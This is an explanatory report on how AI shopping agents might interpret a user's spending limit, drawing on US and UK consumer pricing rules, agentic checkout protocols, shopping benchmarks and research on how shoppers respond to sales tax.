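# Consumer pricing rules as defaults for how AI shopping agents read a budget

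## How people delegate purchases to AI agents, and how a price is built up

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for and compares goods or services on a person's instruction, and in some cases can pay for them. The instruction may include a spending limit, which here means any amount the person states, whether a firm cap, a rough target or a range. Several jurisdictions have laws on what sellers must include in a displayed price, and these cover taxes, booking fees and delivery in some detail. Legislators wrote these laws to regulate sellers, and whether the same definitions can help an agent work out what a buyer meant by a limit is a newer question that few authors have addressed directly.

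Suppose someone asks an agent to "get me two tickets for Saturday's concert for under $400." The agent finds a pair at $170 each, or $340 together. The seller adds a booking fee of $20 per ticket, and tax comes to $30, so the card would be charged $410. The offer is within the limit if the agent counts only the tickets ($340) or the tickets and booking fees ($380), but $10 over if it also counts tax. The instruction doesn't specify which amount the limit applies to, and the agent has to choose one to check it. A friend running the same errand would have the same problem and would probably phone to ask.

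### From request to payment

Shopping agents differ in how much of a purchase they automate, but they follow much the same steps in the same order. The agent first turns the request into criteria it can check, such as the item, date, quantity and spending limit. Then it searches, either by opening merchants' web pages or by using product data that merchants supply. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the second method, in which retailers share their catalogs and promotions with ChatGPT, which looks for products that fit the person's budget and other constraints.

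The agent next compares options and first applies the limit, often before it can see the full cost. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether merchants' websites give an agent enough information to decide on a purchase. One case was a resort stay with a fixed budget. The resort's page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but gave no information about tax, so an agent could not tell from the page whether the stay fitted the budget.

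The resort was not unusual. The researchers scored 330 merchants with online stores by fixed rules and found that an agent could work out the all-in total at only 18. Their software never opened a cart or checkout page, so the figure describes what an agent can know while comparing offers. Many of the other 312 may well have given a full total a few clicks later.

Those clicks fill a cart, which is the next step. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, a set of technical instructions for merchants, ChatGPT sends the merchant's system the cart's contents and information about the buyer, and the merchant's system returns the authoritative state of the order. They exchange updates again whenever the user changes an item, a shipping option or a discount. The amount can therefore change after the agent has chosen the product, and an offer that was within the limit at the comparison step may exceed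 it at this one.

The last steps are confirmation and payment. In ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network then issues a token, as *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains. The token replaces the user's card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number, but the purchase is still charged to the user's ordinary card.

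### What is on offer in late 2026

Google's agentic checkout grew out of a price tracker. The user chooses a product and a target price, and Google watches for a drop. When the price reaches the target, Google notifies the user, who can see an estimated total with shipping and taxes. The user reviews the merchant, the delivery address and the payment method, and taps a button to let the agent buy. According to Google, the agent then visits the merchant's website, confirms that the price matches the amount the user authorized, and pays through Google Pay. If the price has gone up, the purchase does not go through. According to Google's help page, the feature works only for English-language users in the US, and only at some of the stores that take Google Pay.

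A purchase on this system involves two limits. The target price is for the item alone, and Google warns users that shipping and tax are extra. The authorized amount is the total the user confirmed. Under the tracker's rule, someone who sets a $400 target could correctly get an alert for an item that costs $440 delivered. Google's help page also uses "final price" inconsistently. In one place, shipping and tax are "added on top of the final price", while in another, "final price" is the sum that must not exceed the confirmed total.

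OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people complete a purchase inside a ChatGPT conversation. The company scaled it back on March 24, 2026, writing that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". It said merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. OpenAI returned to payments on November 13 with ChatGPT Wallet, which works through personal agents called dots and was offered first to US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

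Users currently approve each total, but the company plans to let them "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, product categories or time periods in advance (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). With approval, an agent that misreads "under $400" produces a poor shortlist or a cart that the user rejects. Once the limit itself authorizes purchases, an agent that makes the same mistake would spend the user's money without that check.

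Google has built a cart that spans retailers, called Universal Cart. Ganapathy (2026), in *An intelligent new shopping cart*, announced its US launch on October 15, in Google Search and the Gemini app. Shoppers can complete some purchases inside the cart. For others, Google sends the shopper to the store's own site to check out, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*.

AI agents can already fill a grocery cart and pay for it, but whether they reach the checkout depends on the retailer, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Amazon moved to block Meta's Muse assistant almost as soon as it could shop there, and United Airlines announced limits on agents in November, according to Steele. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 555 merchant sites with two automated visitors that openly identified themselves. At 105 of the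 sites, neither visitor could read even the home page. Travel had the highest share of closed sites, at 43 percent, though the sample included only 35 travel sites. Fees and taxes can also make up much of the price of travel.

Use of AI for shopping remains modest. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle a transaction, and AI assistants account for less than 1 percent of retailers' web traffic. The card company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. About 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask. Wahba does not report how many of the failures involved price, so the test is evidence that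 agents misread instructions, but not that they misread budgets in particular.

### What a payment mandate records

A payment mandate is a digital record made to establish what a buyer authorized, in case the buyer later objects to an agent's payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two kinds, both with cryptographic signatures that reveal later tampering. An Intent Mandate records what the buyer authorized the agent to do, and a Cart Mandate records a particular basket. The protocol also requires the merchant to sign the checkout it offers, and its specification describes how the parties bring mandates and receipts together in a dispute, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues explain.

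Two related protocols, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol, standardize the messages that an agent and a merchant's system exchange to put together and complete an order. OpenAI uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The Universal Commerce Protocol powers Google's Universal Cart, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search*.

In the cart record, the amounts mostly come with a statement of what they cover. In its instructions to developers, OpenAI asks for separate figures for the subtotal, tax, discounts, fees and total, and requires them to match the merchant's own calculation. An agent that receives such a breakdown for the concert tickets can see that $410 includes $30 of tax.

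In their outline of the protocols, De Valois-Franklin and colleagues mention no field that would mark whether a buyer's limit includes tax. It is safest to treat the point as open, particularly since specifications of this kind change often. A signature ties a person or a merchant to a number. A signed mandate with a maximum of $400 and no further detail would be authentic and tamper-evident, but it would not settle whether the agent should buy the tickets. More broadly, the researchers note that the protocols produce strong evidence for the facts the parties sign, but do not show that the signed cart matched the person's request. The protocols also work only where a merchant has adopted them.

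A protocol could add a second field for what the limit covers. That would help when the buyer has specified this, but the agent would still need a value to enter when the buyer has not.

### The four prices of one purchase

People use "the price" to mean several different sums. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, distinguishes four of them in *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), its guidance on price transparency under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The table applies the four terms to the concert tickets, but here the buyer also takes optional ticket insurance for $15.

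| Term | What it covers | The two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Base price | The price before any added charge, fee or tax | 2 × $170 = $340 |
| Headline price | The price the seller shows most prominently, whatever it includes | $340 + $40 = $380, if the seller includes the fee but not the tax |
| Total price (under the UK Act) | The price with every fee, tax and charge that the buyer will necessarily pay | $340 + $40 + $30 = $410 |
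| Final price | Everything this particular buyer pays, with chosen extras | $410 + $15 = $425 |

Unlike the other prices, the headline price depends on the seller's presentation rather than on the parts of the bill. Another seller could put $340 or $410 in the largest type for the same seats. The CMA expects the headline price to equal the total price in most cases. What "total price" includes varies from law to law, so the term means little without reference to a specific law. A US federal rule on lodging and event tickets, for example, lets sellers leave out government charges. The final price is the amount that leaves the buyer's account, and that definition does not depend on any statute.

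Delivery is part of the total price only if the buyer can't avoid paying for it. If the buyer of a sofa can't collect it, delivery is a mandatory charge and belongs in the total price under the UK Act. If the concertgoer can download the tickets free but chooses to have them posted, postage is an optional extra and appears only in the final price.

Two selling practices make these sums hard to see. The first is drip pricing, in which a seller shows an initial price and adds mandatory charges later in the purchase. A ticket site might show a pair of tickets at $340 in its search results, $380 once the buyer has picked seats, and $410 on the payment page. Drip pricing also makes offers harder to compare. If a rival site shows a similar pair at $395 with everything included, the rival looks $55 more expensive in the search results but is $15 cheaper in total. An agent that ranks offers by the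 first price it finds will rank the more expensive offer higher.

In partitioned pricing, the seller lists the parts of the price without giving their sum, as in "$340 plus $40 booking fee plus $30 tax." The CMA objects that this can mislead people about the true price and makes like-for-like comparison harder. It should be less of a problem for an agent than for a person in a hurry, since an agent can reliably add three numbers. But if the listing says "plus tax" without giving a rate, the agent cannot calculate the total, as on the resort's rate page.

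None of these terms settles which price the buyer had in mind, so the agent needs a default interpretation to use unless the user indicates otherwise. An agent that defaults to the final price rejects the $410 tickets and keeps looking, while one that defaults to the price before tax compares $380 with the limit and goes ahead with the purchase. If the user had written "under $400 before tax" or "$400 all in", the agent would not have needed a default. Google's price tracker avoids the problem by publishing a fixed definition of its target price, which is feasible for a form field that accepts one number. In a chat request, the number can appear in any sentence, and people do not usually define it.

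## What a spending limit leaves unsaid

"Under $400" in the concert request leaves five things open, and any of them can change which offers an agent should accept. They are the limit's form (a cap, a target or a range), its scope (which charges count), its unit (per ticket, per night or per order), its period (the first month or the whole contract) and its firmness (whether the buyer would take $402). This five-way split is a convenience rather than an established scheme, and some of the categories overlap.

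A buyer can close most of these gaps by writing carefully. In an example from De Valois-Franklin and colleagues, a buyer asks for a return flight on fixed dates for "one adult" with a single carry-on bag, sets a cap of $200 "in total", and wants a full refund if they cancel within the first 24 hours. "One adult" fixes the unit, "in total" fixes the scope, and mentioning the bag settles whether to include an extra that many airlines charge for. Most people don't write to friends this carefully, and they probably won't write to agents this carefully either.

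The gaps are often harmless. If the agent finds two good seats for $250 with everything included, it can buy them on almost any reading of "under $400". Problems arise with pivotal offers, which fit the limit on one reading and exceed it on another, such as the tickets at $380 before tax and $410 after.

### A cap, a target or a range

A cap excludes only offers that cost too much, while a target also excludes offers that cost too little. Suppose someone asks for "a wedding present, around $100" and the agent finds a well-reviewed toaster for $55. If the agent treats $100 as a cap, the toaster is a bargain. But the buyer may well have picked $100 because it seemed right for the occasion, and the $55 toaster would then be the wrong present.

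*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that fill baskets in a simulated shop, builds this difference into its scoring. Of its 291 shopping requests, 100 state a cap, 88 an approximate target and 103 an explicit range. An agent asked to spend "around 300 yuan" can fail by spending 240. Li, Mao and colleagues reason that a much cheaper basket probably holds lower-grade goods, smaller quantities or an incomplete set.

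In a questionnaire, 35 people saw shopping requests with target amounts at various price levels. For each request, they gave the lowest and highest final payment they would still call "about" the stated amount. The median respondent's range ran from 17 percent below the target to 13 percent above it, which would be $332 to $452 for "about $400".

The researchers simplified this to 15 percent in both directions, with a minimum of 5 yuan, and then rounded the ends of the band outward. In their example, a basket that costs 298.14 yuan produces the request "around 300" and an accepted band of 250 to 350. The top of that band is almost 17 percent above 300, whereas a 13 percent margin would end at 339. So an agent could spend 345 yuan and pass, although the median respondent would have called that too much.

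Thirty-five answers are a reasonable basis for a benchmark that needs some tolerance, but they are thin evidence about buyers in general. They also can't settle the concert case, because the researchers asked about final payments and so had fixed which charges count before anyone answered. A respondent who accepts 339 yuan for "about 300" has shown how far over 300 they will go, but not whether the 300 included delivery. The 13 percent also applies to budgets worded with "about", and someone who writes "under $400" may allow nothing above it.

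Even a plain cap can either include or exclude the limit itself. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) includes a prompt for WebShop, a simulated store for testing agents, that requires a price "strictly below the stated limit," so a $400 item would fail a $400 limit. *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents remember earlier steps, has a shopping task in which the basket "must not exceed" $220, so exactly $220 passes. Hardly any buyer would care about a one-cent difference, but a programmer has to choose one rule.

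### Which charges count

Scope is the problem in the concert example, and tax is only one of the charges involved. Li and colleagues illustrate their payment rules with an order of goods worth 150 yuan. Two coupons take off 20 and 13 yuan, which leaves 117, and delivery adds 5, so the shopper pays 122. Under a cap of 120 yuan, the order would fit after the coupons but not once delivery was added. It would also be over the cap at list price, so the question of scope includes discounts as well as fees.

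The benchmark's template for a capped request limits "the final payable", and the researchers count coupons and delivery fees in that amount, so the agent does not have to guess what the limit covers.

Tips are harder because the buyer isn't legally required to pay them. Suppose a buyer who normally tips $6 asks for "dinner delivered for under $40", and the food, tax and delivery come to $36. An agent that checks only mandatory charges will accept the order, but the buyer will spend $42 with the usual tip. The agent could stay within the limit by tipping less than $4, but then it would be deciding for the buyer how much to tip.

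Refundable deposits raise a different problem, because a spending limit can be a limit on cost or on available cash. Suppose a buyer asks for a weekend flat for under $400. Rent, cleaning and tax come to $360, and the host also takes a $200 deposit and returns it a week after the stay. The flat fits with $40 to spare if the buyer is limiting what the weekend costs. But if $400 is all the buyer has in the bank, the $560 payment will fail or overdraw the account. The agent can't tell from "under $400" which limit the buyer means. Mail-in rebates create the same problem, since the buyer pays the full amount first and gets some of it back later.

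### Per what, and for how long

A request for "a hotel in Chicago, three nights, under $250" could mean $250 a night or $250 for the stay. Market prices give the agent a clue. If no hotel in the city costs less than $100 a night, the buyer more likely meant the nightly rate. But the buyer may not know what hotels cost in Chicago. An agent that always picks a reading it can satisfy will also be biased toward the more expensive one, because more offers fit it.

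The concert request has the same gap. "Two tickets for Saturday's concert for under $400" most naturally means under $400 for the pair, but ticket sites often list prices per seat. A buyer who has just been looking at one of these sites could mean under $400 each, which would double the amount the agent may spend.

When a shopper asks for several different items, the spending limit may apply to each item, each order or the whole errand. In the *MemoryArena* task, the agent buys a cleanser, then a toner and so on, and the instructions limit the cost of all items "combined" to $220. An agent that buys the products one at a time therefore has to keep a running total. If the request is only for "a cleanser and a toner under $40", without the word "combined", the limit could apply to each product or to the two together.

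When an errand is split across stores, a spending limit could apply to each order or to the total. In the takeout part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, each store is a separate order with its own delivery fee, which the store waives above a threshold. Suppose two stores each charge 6 yuan for delivery on orders below 50 yuan. A 60-yuan meal costs 60 yuan from one store but 72 yuan if split evenly between the two. Each 36-yuan order would meet a limit of 40 yuan per order, but the total would exceed a 70-yuan limit on the meal. Li and colleagues add the orders together.

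When a payment repeats, it matters which period the limit covers. Suppose a buyer wants home internet "for under $50 a month", and a provider offers a two-year contract at $40 a month in the first year and $65 in the second. The first year's bills are within the limit, but the second year's are well over it, and the average over the contract is slightly over at $52.50. A buyer who plans to move out after a year might accept the offer if the contract allows early exit, but most others would probably feel misled.

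The reverse happens with software that costs $12 a month but charges for a full year upfront. It fits "under $15 a month", but the first charge is $144. As with the deposit, the real constraint may be the buyer's bank balance rather than the monthly limit.

### How firm the number is

An agent given a $400 limit might find a pair of seats behind a pillar for $398 and a pair with a clear view for $402, all charges included. Many buyers would want the second pair. A buyer paying with a $400 gift card cannot buy it, and one whose employer reimburses up to $400 may have to pay the difference. The agent can probably judge how firm a limit is better from its source than from its wording. A limit from an expense policy can be exact to the cent, while one that a person made up while typing is usually less strict.

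The WebShop prompt in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* shows how easily a firm limit can conflict with a second instruction. It requires a price strictly below the limit, but also requires the agent to buy the closest available product if it is about to use up its 60 steps. It doesn't specify whether the closest product may be above the limit. In a simulated store, the agent loses a point for a wrong guess. If the agent had a working payment card, the developer would have to decide which instruction takes priority.

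Firmness is also hard to distinguish from scope when the agent sees only what the buyer accepts. Suppose the buyer approves the $410 cart. The $400 limit may have excluded tax, or it may have included tax and the buyer decided that $10 was not worth arguing about. If the buyer then asks for a laptop under $1,000, an agent that inferred "before tax" would buy one that costs $990 plus $80 in tax, while an agent that inferred a 2.5 percent tolerance would spend no more than $1,025 in total. One approval doesn't show which inference is right, and a long record of approvals would help only if it included purchases with different amounts of tax.

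### Knowing about a tax and counting it

A researcher could settle the scope question by showing people a request for something "under $400" with an itemized bill and asking whether the purchase stayed within the limit. A search of preprints found no such study, though marketing journals or retailers' own research may contain one. The closest evidence concerns how shoppers respond to sales tax.

*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) reports an experiment at a supermarket in a middle-income suburb in Northern California. The shelf tags showed prices before tax, and the store added sales tax of 7.375 percent at the register. For three weeks in early 2006, the researchers put a second tag under the original one for about 750 cosmetics, hair care accessories and deodorants. The new tag showed the shelf price, the tax and the total. The amount due at the register did not change.

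They compared sales of the tagged products with sales of other toiletries in the same aisle and of toiletries in two similar stores in nearby cities. Weekly sales of the tagged products fell by about 2.2 units per product category, or 7.6 percent, from a base of 29. If shoppers had already been counting the tax, the tags should not have changed sales.

The size of the fall shows roughly how much of the tax shoppers had been counting. The researchers estimated that a 1 percent price increase for these goods reduces sales by 1.59 percent. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, revealing it should have reduced sales as much as a 7.375 percent price increase would, by about 11.7 percent. The actual fall was about 65 percent of that, so shoppers had been responding to the tax about 35 percent as strongly as to an equal increase in the posted price.

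The experiment covered one store for three weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that hundreds of new tags might have put customers off for other reasons. When they compared the result with thousands of made-up treatments in their own sales data, about 7 percent of these showed a fall in sales at least as large, so the finding is less secure than the standard tests suggest. They therefore also studied beer, using tax changes in US states between 1970 and 2003. The posted price of beer includes excise tax, while sales tax is added at the register. In the simplest version of the analysis, a 1 percent rise in price through excise tax reduced beer consumption by 0.87 percent, and an equal rise through sales tax reduced it by 0.20 percent. The gap persisted over three years, so a slow reaction to new tax rates is unlikely to explain it.

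Ignorance of the tax does not explain it either. In August 2006 the team surveyed 91 customers on their way into the same supermarket. Three quarters gave a sales tax rate within half a percentage point of the true 7.375 percent, which was also the most common answer. The median customer correctly identified whether seven of eight listed products were taxable. Many of the mistakes involved cola, which California taxed, and cookies, which it did not. Many customers said they did not think about taxes while shopping.

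A smaller test with undergraduates comes closer to the budget question. The researchers showed a class a photograph of the supermarket shelf and asked each student to pick two products and write down "the total bill due at the register". Only 18 percent came within 25 cents of the total with tax. Most left out the tax even though the question was about the bill at the register, and the most common answer was the sum of the two shelf prices. When the students saw a second photograph with the tax-inclusive tags, 75 percent came within 25 cents, though having done the task once already may have helped a little.

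In a later online experiment, reported in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones had 2,998 consumers buy common household products with tax rates that varied in size and visibility. On average, these consumers also underreacted to taxes that were not fully visible. The paper is mainly about how much people differ in their response, which matters for shopping agents too. An average response of 35 percent could mean that everyone counts about a third of the tax, or that about a third of shoppers count all of it and the rest count none. In the second case, no single reading of "under $400" would suit everyone.

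Buyers mostly ignore tax when they shop, but the experiments don't establish that they mean their spending limits before tax. A person can know the tax rate, as the surveyed customers did, and still not use it when choosing a deodorant. The same person might or might not want an agent to count tax against a stated limit, which may depend on how they arrived at the number.

Suppose two shoppers in the supermarket's town both ask for a taxable item under $400. One chose that limit after seeing online that good items of that kind cost a little less than $400 before tax, so she would probably accept a final price of up to $429.50. The other decided he can afford $400 and hasn't thought about tax. For him the agent should stop at a pre-tax price of about $372.50, because anything higher would cost him more than $400 with tax. Both shoppers were inattentive to tax in the sense that Chetty and colleagues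 measured, but the highest pre-tax price the agent should accept is about $27.50 lower for him than for her.

The economists' own analysis tends to support the second shopper's view, but only because of an assumption. To calculate how much a tax harms consumers, Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose in line with their true preferences when the full price is plainly visible, so they treat choices made when the tax is out of sight as mistakes. If a developer made the same assumption about budgets, an agent would apply the limit to the price with tax, because the buyer would look at that amount if she could see it. This extends their argument to a problem they did not study, and it is more plausible for someone who is short of money than for the shopper who took her number from pre-tax listings.

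They also explain why ignoring tax can be sensible. In one of their examples, a person who spends $1,000 on a good loses only about $5 in well-being by overlooking a 10 percent tax, because the tax changes the ideal amount to buy only slightly. But when a price is close to a spending limit, a few dollars of tax can make an acceptable offer unacceptable. If the limit is firm, overlooking the tax may lead to a declined card.

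### How agency law reads an instruction

People had to interpret loosely worded errands long before software did, and courts developed rules for disputes about them. In the United States, the best-known summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Courts often cite it, but it is not a statute, because its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement calls the person who gives instructions the principal and the person who carries them out the agent.

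The rule does not apply directly to a shopping agent. Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between one person and another, and software is not a person in that sense. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, argues that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal and social one, though both fields recognize the problem of under-specified instructions. The method of reading an instruction can carry over, but not any conclusion about who is liable when the reading is wrong.

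Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent should read the word as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and the agent's duty to act in the principal's interest. The test applies to the agent's understanding when it decides how to act, so an interpretation doesn't become unreasonable merely because the principal later dislikes the result. Under section 8.09, the agent must also stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions.

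For the concert tickets, the part about incidental acts helps determine which charges the agent may pay, but not whether those charges count toward the $400. Open Casebook gives the example of an agent who has to drive a package across the country and may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf because the trip requires it. By the same reasoning, an agent with authority to buy tickets may pay the booking fee and the tax, since it cannot get the tickets otherwise. This reasoning does not cover the optional $15 insurance, because the buyer can attend the concert without it. But a driver given "$400 for the trip" has permission to buy gasoline and may still have to fit it within the $400, and the same question arises for the tax on the tickets.

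The agent therefore has to interpret the limit, and it should start with what it knows about this buyer. If she told it last month that her budgets always include tax and fees, it has no authority to spend $410, even if most people would mean something else. It does have that authority if she has said that she always budgets before tax.

Without such a statement, the agent has to rely on context. If she had pasted a link to the $380 listing and asked for "these or something similar, under $400," a reasonable assistant could conclude that her limit applied to listed prices like that one. If she had written that she has $400 left until payday, it would count every charge. The duty to act in her interest probably favors the stricter reading when the evidence is balanced, since a charge she didn't agree to is usually worse than a delay. This is an inference from the rule, and it is weaker if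 the concert is about to sell out, because missing it would also be a loss to her.

When neither her history nor the conversation helps, the agent has to go by what a reasonable person would take "under $400" to mean, which depends partly on what buyers usually mean by it. A direct survey would be useful here. The answer may well vary by place. The supermarket's customers in California saw prices without tax on every shelf, so they could easily have formed a budget from pre-tax numbers. Someone who has only ever seen prices that include tax has had much less reason to keep a separate pre-tax figure in mind.

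## What the law counts as the price

The prices people see every day depend partly on what the law requires sellers to show, and the requirements differ most over tax and delivery. Suppose someone asks an agent for two nights in a hotel for under $400. The room costs $340 for both nights, a mandatory resort fee adds $50, and 14 percent tax on that $390 adds $54.60, so the guest will pay $444.60. A hotel in the United States may advertise that stay at $390, while one advertising to British customers has to show the equivalent of $444.60.

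### Tickets and hotels in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law in the US. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) took effect on May 12, 2025, as Part 464 of Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, so it applies to the concert tickets and the hotel stay but not to a laptop, a sofa or a restaurant meal. According to FTC staff guidance, it generally does not cover cinema tickets but does cover home rentals on platforms such as Airbnb. The FTC had proposed a rule for the whole economy in November 2023 and narrowed it after receiving more than 60,800 comments.

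Under section 464.1, the total price is "the maximum total of all fees or charges a consumer must pay" for the product, including anything extra the customer has to buy in the same transaction. Sellers may leave out government charges, shipping and optional extras. A seller that displays any price for a ticket or a room must display the total price more prominently than other pricing information.

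Sellers can delay disclosing the charges they leave out of the total price, but before the customer agrees to pay, they must disclose the nature, purpose and amount of each one. They must also show the final amount of payment at least as prominently as the total price. The hotel could lawfully show $390 in its search results and $444.60 on the payment page, so an agent that read only the search results would underestimate the payment by $54.60.

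Hotels can choose whether to include tax in the advertised price, so a second hotel with identical charges could advertise $444.60 and also comply, though it would look $54.60 more expensive in search results.

The FTC declined to define "mandatory", saying the answer depends on the facts of each transaction. But it said one sign of a mandatory charge is that the customer can't reasonably avoid it. Another is that the customer needs the extra item to use the product for its intended purpose, so a hotel that charges for towels has to include the towel fee in its price. FTC staff also treat a fee as mandatory if the seller adds it automatically and removes it only when a customer notices and objects.

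The same fee can be mandatory at one seller and optional at another. If a ticket site adds 3 percent for credit cards and accepts no other practical form of payment, the surcharge belongs in the total price. The surcharge doesn't belong in the total at a comedy club's box office that also takes cash and debit cards without one. But if the buyer has given a shopping agent only a credit card, the agent can't avoid the box office's surcharge, even though the rule treats it as optional.

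The total price is a maximum, so a customer may pay less. The FTC chose the word "maximum" so that sellers could still apply discounts after disclosing the total. According to FTC staff, a hotel that advertises to everyone can't use its price for rewards members as the total price. An agent that doesn't know the buyer is a member could therefore reject a room the buyer can afford.

The reasons for leaving out tax come mostly from state tax law, not from how people budget. In the first draft, "government charges" covered only charges that a government imposed on consumers. Commenters pointed out that several states legally impose sales tax on the seller, even though the customer pays it. A tax policy group added that only six states define hotel occupancy tax as a tax on the guest. Under the draft, hotels in the other states would have had to include that tax in their advertised prices. Commenters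 also noted that many states prohibit sellers from including sales tax in a listed price.

The FTC responded by changing the definition to cover charges that a government imposes "on the transaction", whoever is legally liable. A hotel still can't leave a share of its own property or income tax out of the price, because those taxes do not arise from the booking.

Sellers can leave shipping out of the total price because they may not know its exact cost until the end of a transaction. They can use flat rates or national averages for shipping if these reasonably reflect what it costs to send the goods. The total price must include handling charges, such as the labor of packing an order. It must also include any fee for delivering an electronic ticket if the customer can't buy the ticket online without paying it. The lowest total the seller can advertise for the concert tickets is therefore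 $380, which includes the booking fees but not the $30 of tax.

### Why US flights and hotels differ

Someone who books a flight and a hotel on the same US travel site may see tax included in the flight price but not in the hotel price. The Department of Transportation's full-fare rule, 14 CFR 399.84, requires advertised airfares to include tax. It also covers packages that combine a flight with a hotel. The advertised fare can exclude charges for checked bags and other optional services.

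Expedia Group, an online travel company, raised this mismatch when the FTC was writing its fees rule. Customers shopping for a package could see a different price from those shopping for the flight and the room separately. The company asked the FTC to require tax in lodging prices as well. The agency declined to impose that requirement on lodging alone and noted that hotels could include tax voluntarily.

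Suppose the traveler also needs a flight that costs $300 with tax, and a package combining it with the hotel offers no discount. The package must be advertised at $744.60, but the flight and hotel can be advertised separately at $300 and $390, for a total of $690. An agent that simply added the advertised prices would reject the package and accept the separate bookings under a $700 trip limit, even though both options cost $744.60.

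The Department of Transportation announced in September 2025 that it planned to revisit its rules on ticket pricing and advertising, so a developer should check the current text before relying on the difference.

### The UK's fully inclusive price

Section 230 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has been in force since April 6, 2025. The official text, current to August 14, 2026, defines the total price as including "any fees, taxes, charges or other payments that the consumer will necessarily incur". Unlike the US federal rule, the section is not limited to particular industries. It generally applies whenever a business tells consumers about a product and its price, whether on a shelf label, in a search result or in a radio advertisement.

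The CMA treats a charge as mandatory if the consumer cannot buy the advertised product without paying it. A charge remains mandatory even if the buyer could avoid it by buying another product or paying for a membership. Some charges also count as mandatory because most buyers will face them. For example, a company that installs solar panels should normally include scaffolding in its initial price, and can reduce the quote if a house doesn't need it.

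A price offered to consumers always includes value added tax (VAT), the UK's sales tax. It generally excludes taxes on owning something, so the price of a television does not include the TV licence. New cars are an exception because a separate legal requirement adds the first year of vehicle tax to the price.

Under the UK Act, the total price excludes a deposit that the business will automatically refund unless it has reason to keep it. The weekend flat with the $200 deposit would therefore have a total price equivalent to $360. That figure suits a budget meant to limit cost, but not one set by how much cash the user has available.

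#### Delivery and per-order fees

If the buyer can't avoid paying for delivery, the charge is mandatory even when the seller offers a choice between standard and express. The seller must include the cheapest option in the initial price and update the total if the buyer picks a more expensive one.

If a shop waives its delivery charge above a certain order value, the CMA expects the total price to include the full charge until the basket qualifies. Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery but nothing on orders over £40. A £38 basket has a total price of £43, and adding a £3 pair of socks reduces the total to £41. With a limit of £42, the agent could buy the larger basket but not the smaller one. It would miss this option if it judged each item separately.

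When one delivery charge covers several items, the seller may show the price of each item without it, as long as it explains the charge and displays a clear running total. In one of the CMA's examples, an online shop sells a lamp for £25 and a set of plates for £30, and charges £5.99 to deliver an order. The running total is £30.99 with the lamp alone and £60.99 with both. An agent that priced the items as two separate orders would get a total of £66.98, because it would count delivery twice.

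Booking fees can cause the same mistake. If event tickets cost £20 each plus a £2.50 fee per order, an advertisement should give the price as "from £22.50", since that is the least anyone can pay. Two tickets bought together cost £42.50, but an agent with a £44 limit might double the advertised price to £45 and wrongly reject them.

#### Local taxes and charges due later

Local tourist taxes and resort fees go into the total price even if the guest pays them on arrival. In another CMA example, a family of two adults and two children searches for a cottage for seven nights. The cottage costs £950, and a local tax of £2 per adult per night adds £28. Because the search includes the number of guests and the length of stay, the website must show £978 in the search results.

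Whether a charge counts toward the price doesn't depend on which business collects it or in what currency. The CMA describes a car rental that costs £600 at booking plus a €500 fee, about £434, for dropping the car off in another country. The website shows a total of £1,034 and explains how much is due now and how much later. An agent that checked only the £600 payment against a £1,000 limit would approve a rental that exceeds the limit by £34.

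#### Monthly contracts

For a contract that the customer can cancel at any time, the total price is the full amount due in each period. If the contract has a minimum term, the CMA's *Providing clear and accurate information about prices* explains that the seller can give either the cumulative price for the whole term or the monthly price together with the number of months. A gym that charges £70 a month for a year and a £30 joining fee can comply by stating a total of £870.

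A seller that quotes monthly prices has to include any joining fee in the first month's price. In the CMA's example, a leisure centre charges £30 for the first month and £20 for each of the next eleven. The first payment exceeds a buyer's limit of £25 a month, but the monthly average over the year is £20.83. The seller may legally present the contract's price by the month or by the year, so the agent can't use the law to work out which period the buyer meant.

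#### When the seller can't yet calculate a total

Some products have no fixed total price until the buyer gives more details. Sellers price rope by length, minced meat by weight and airport transfers by distance. In these cases section 230 requires the seller to give enough information for the consumer to calculate the total, and to display that information as prominently as the part of the price the seller can already state. The CMA's summary gives the example of made-to-measure curtains at £25 per metre, plus £9.95 for delivery. A buyer who needs six metres can calculate a total of £159.95.

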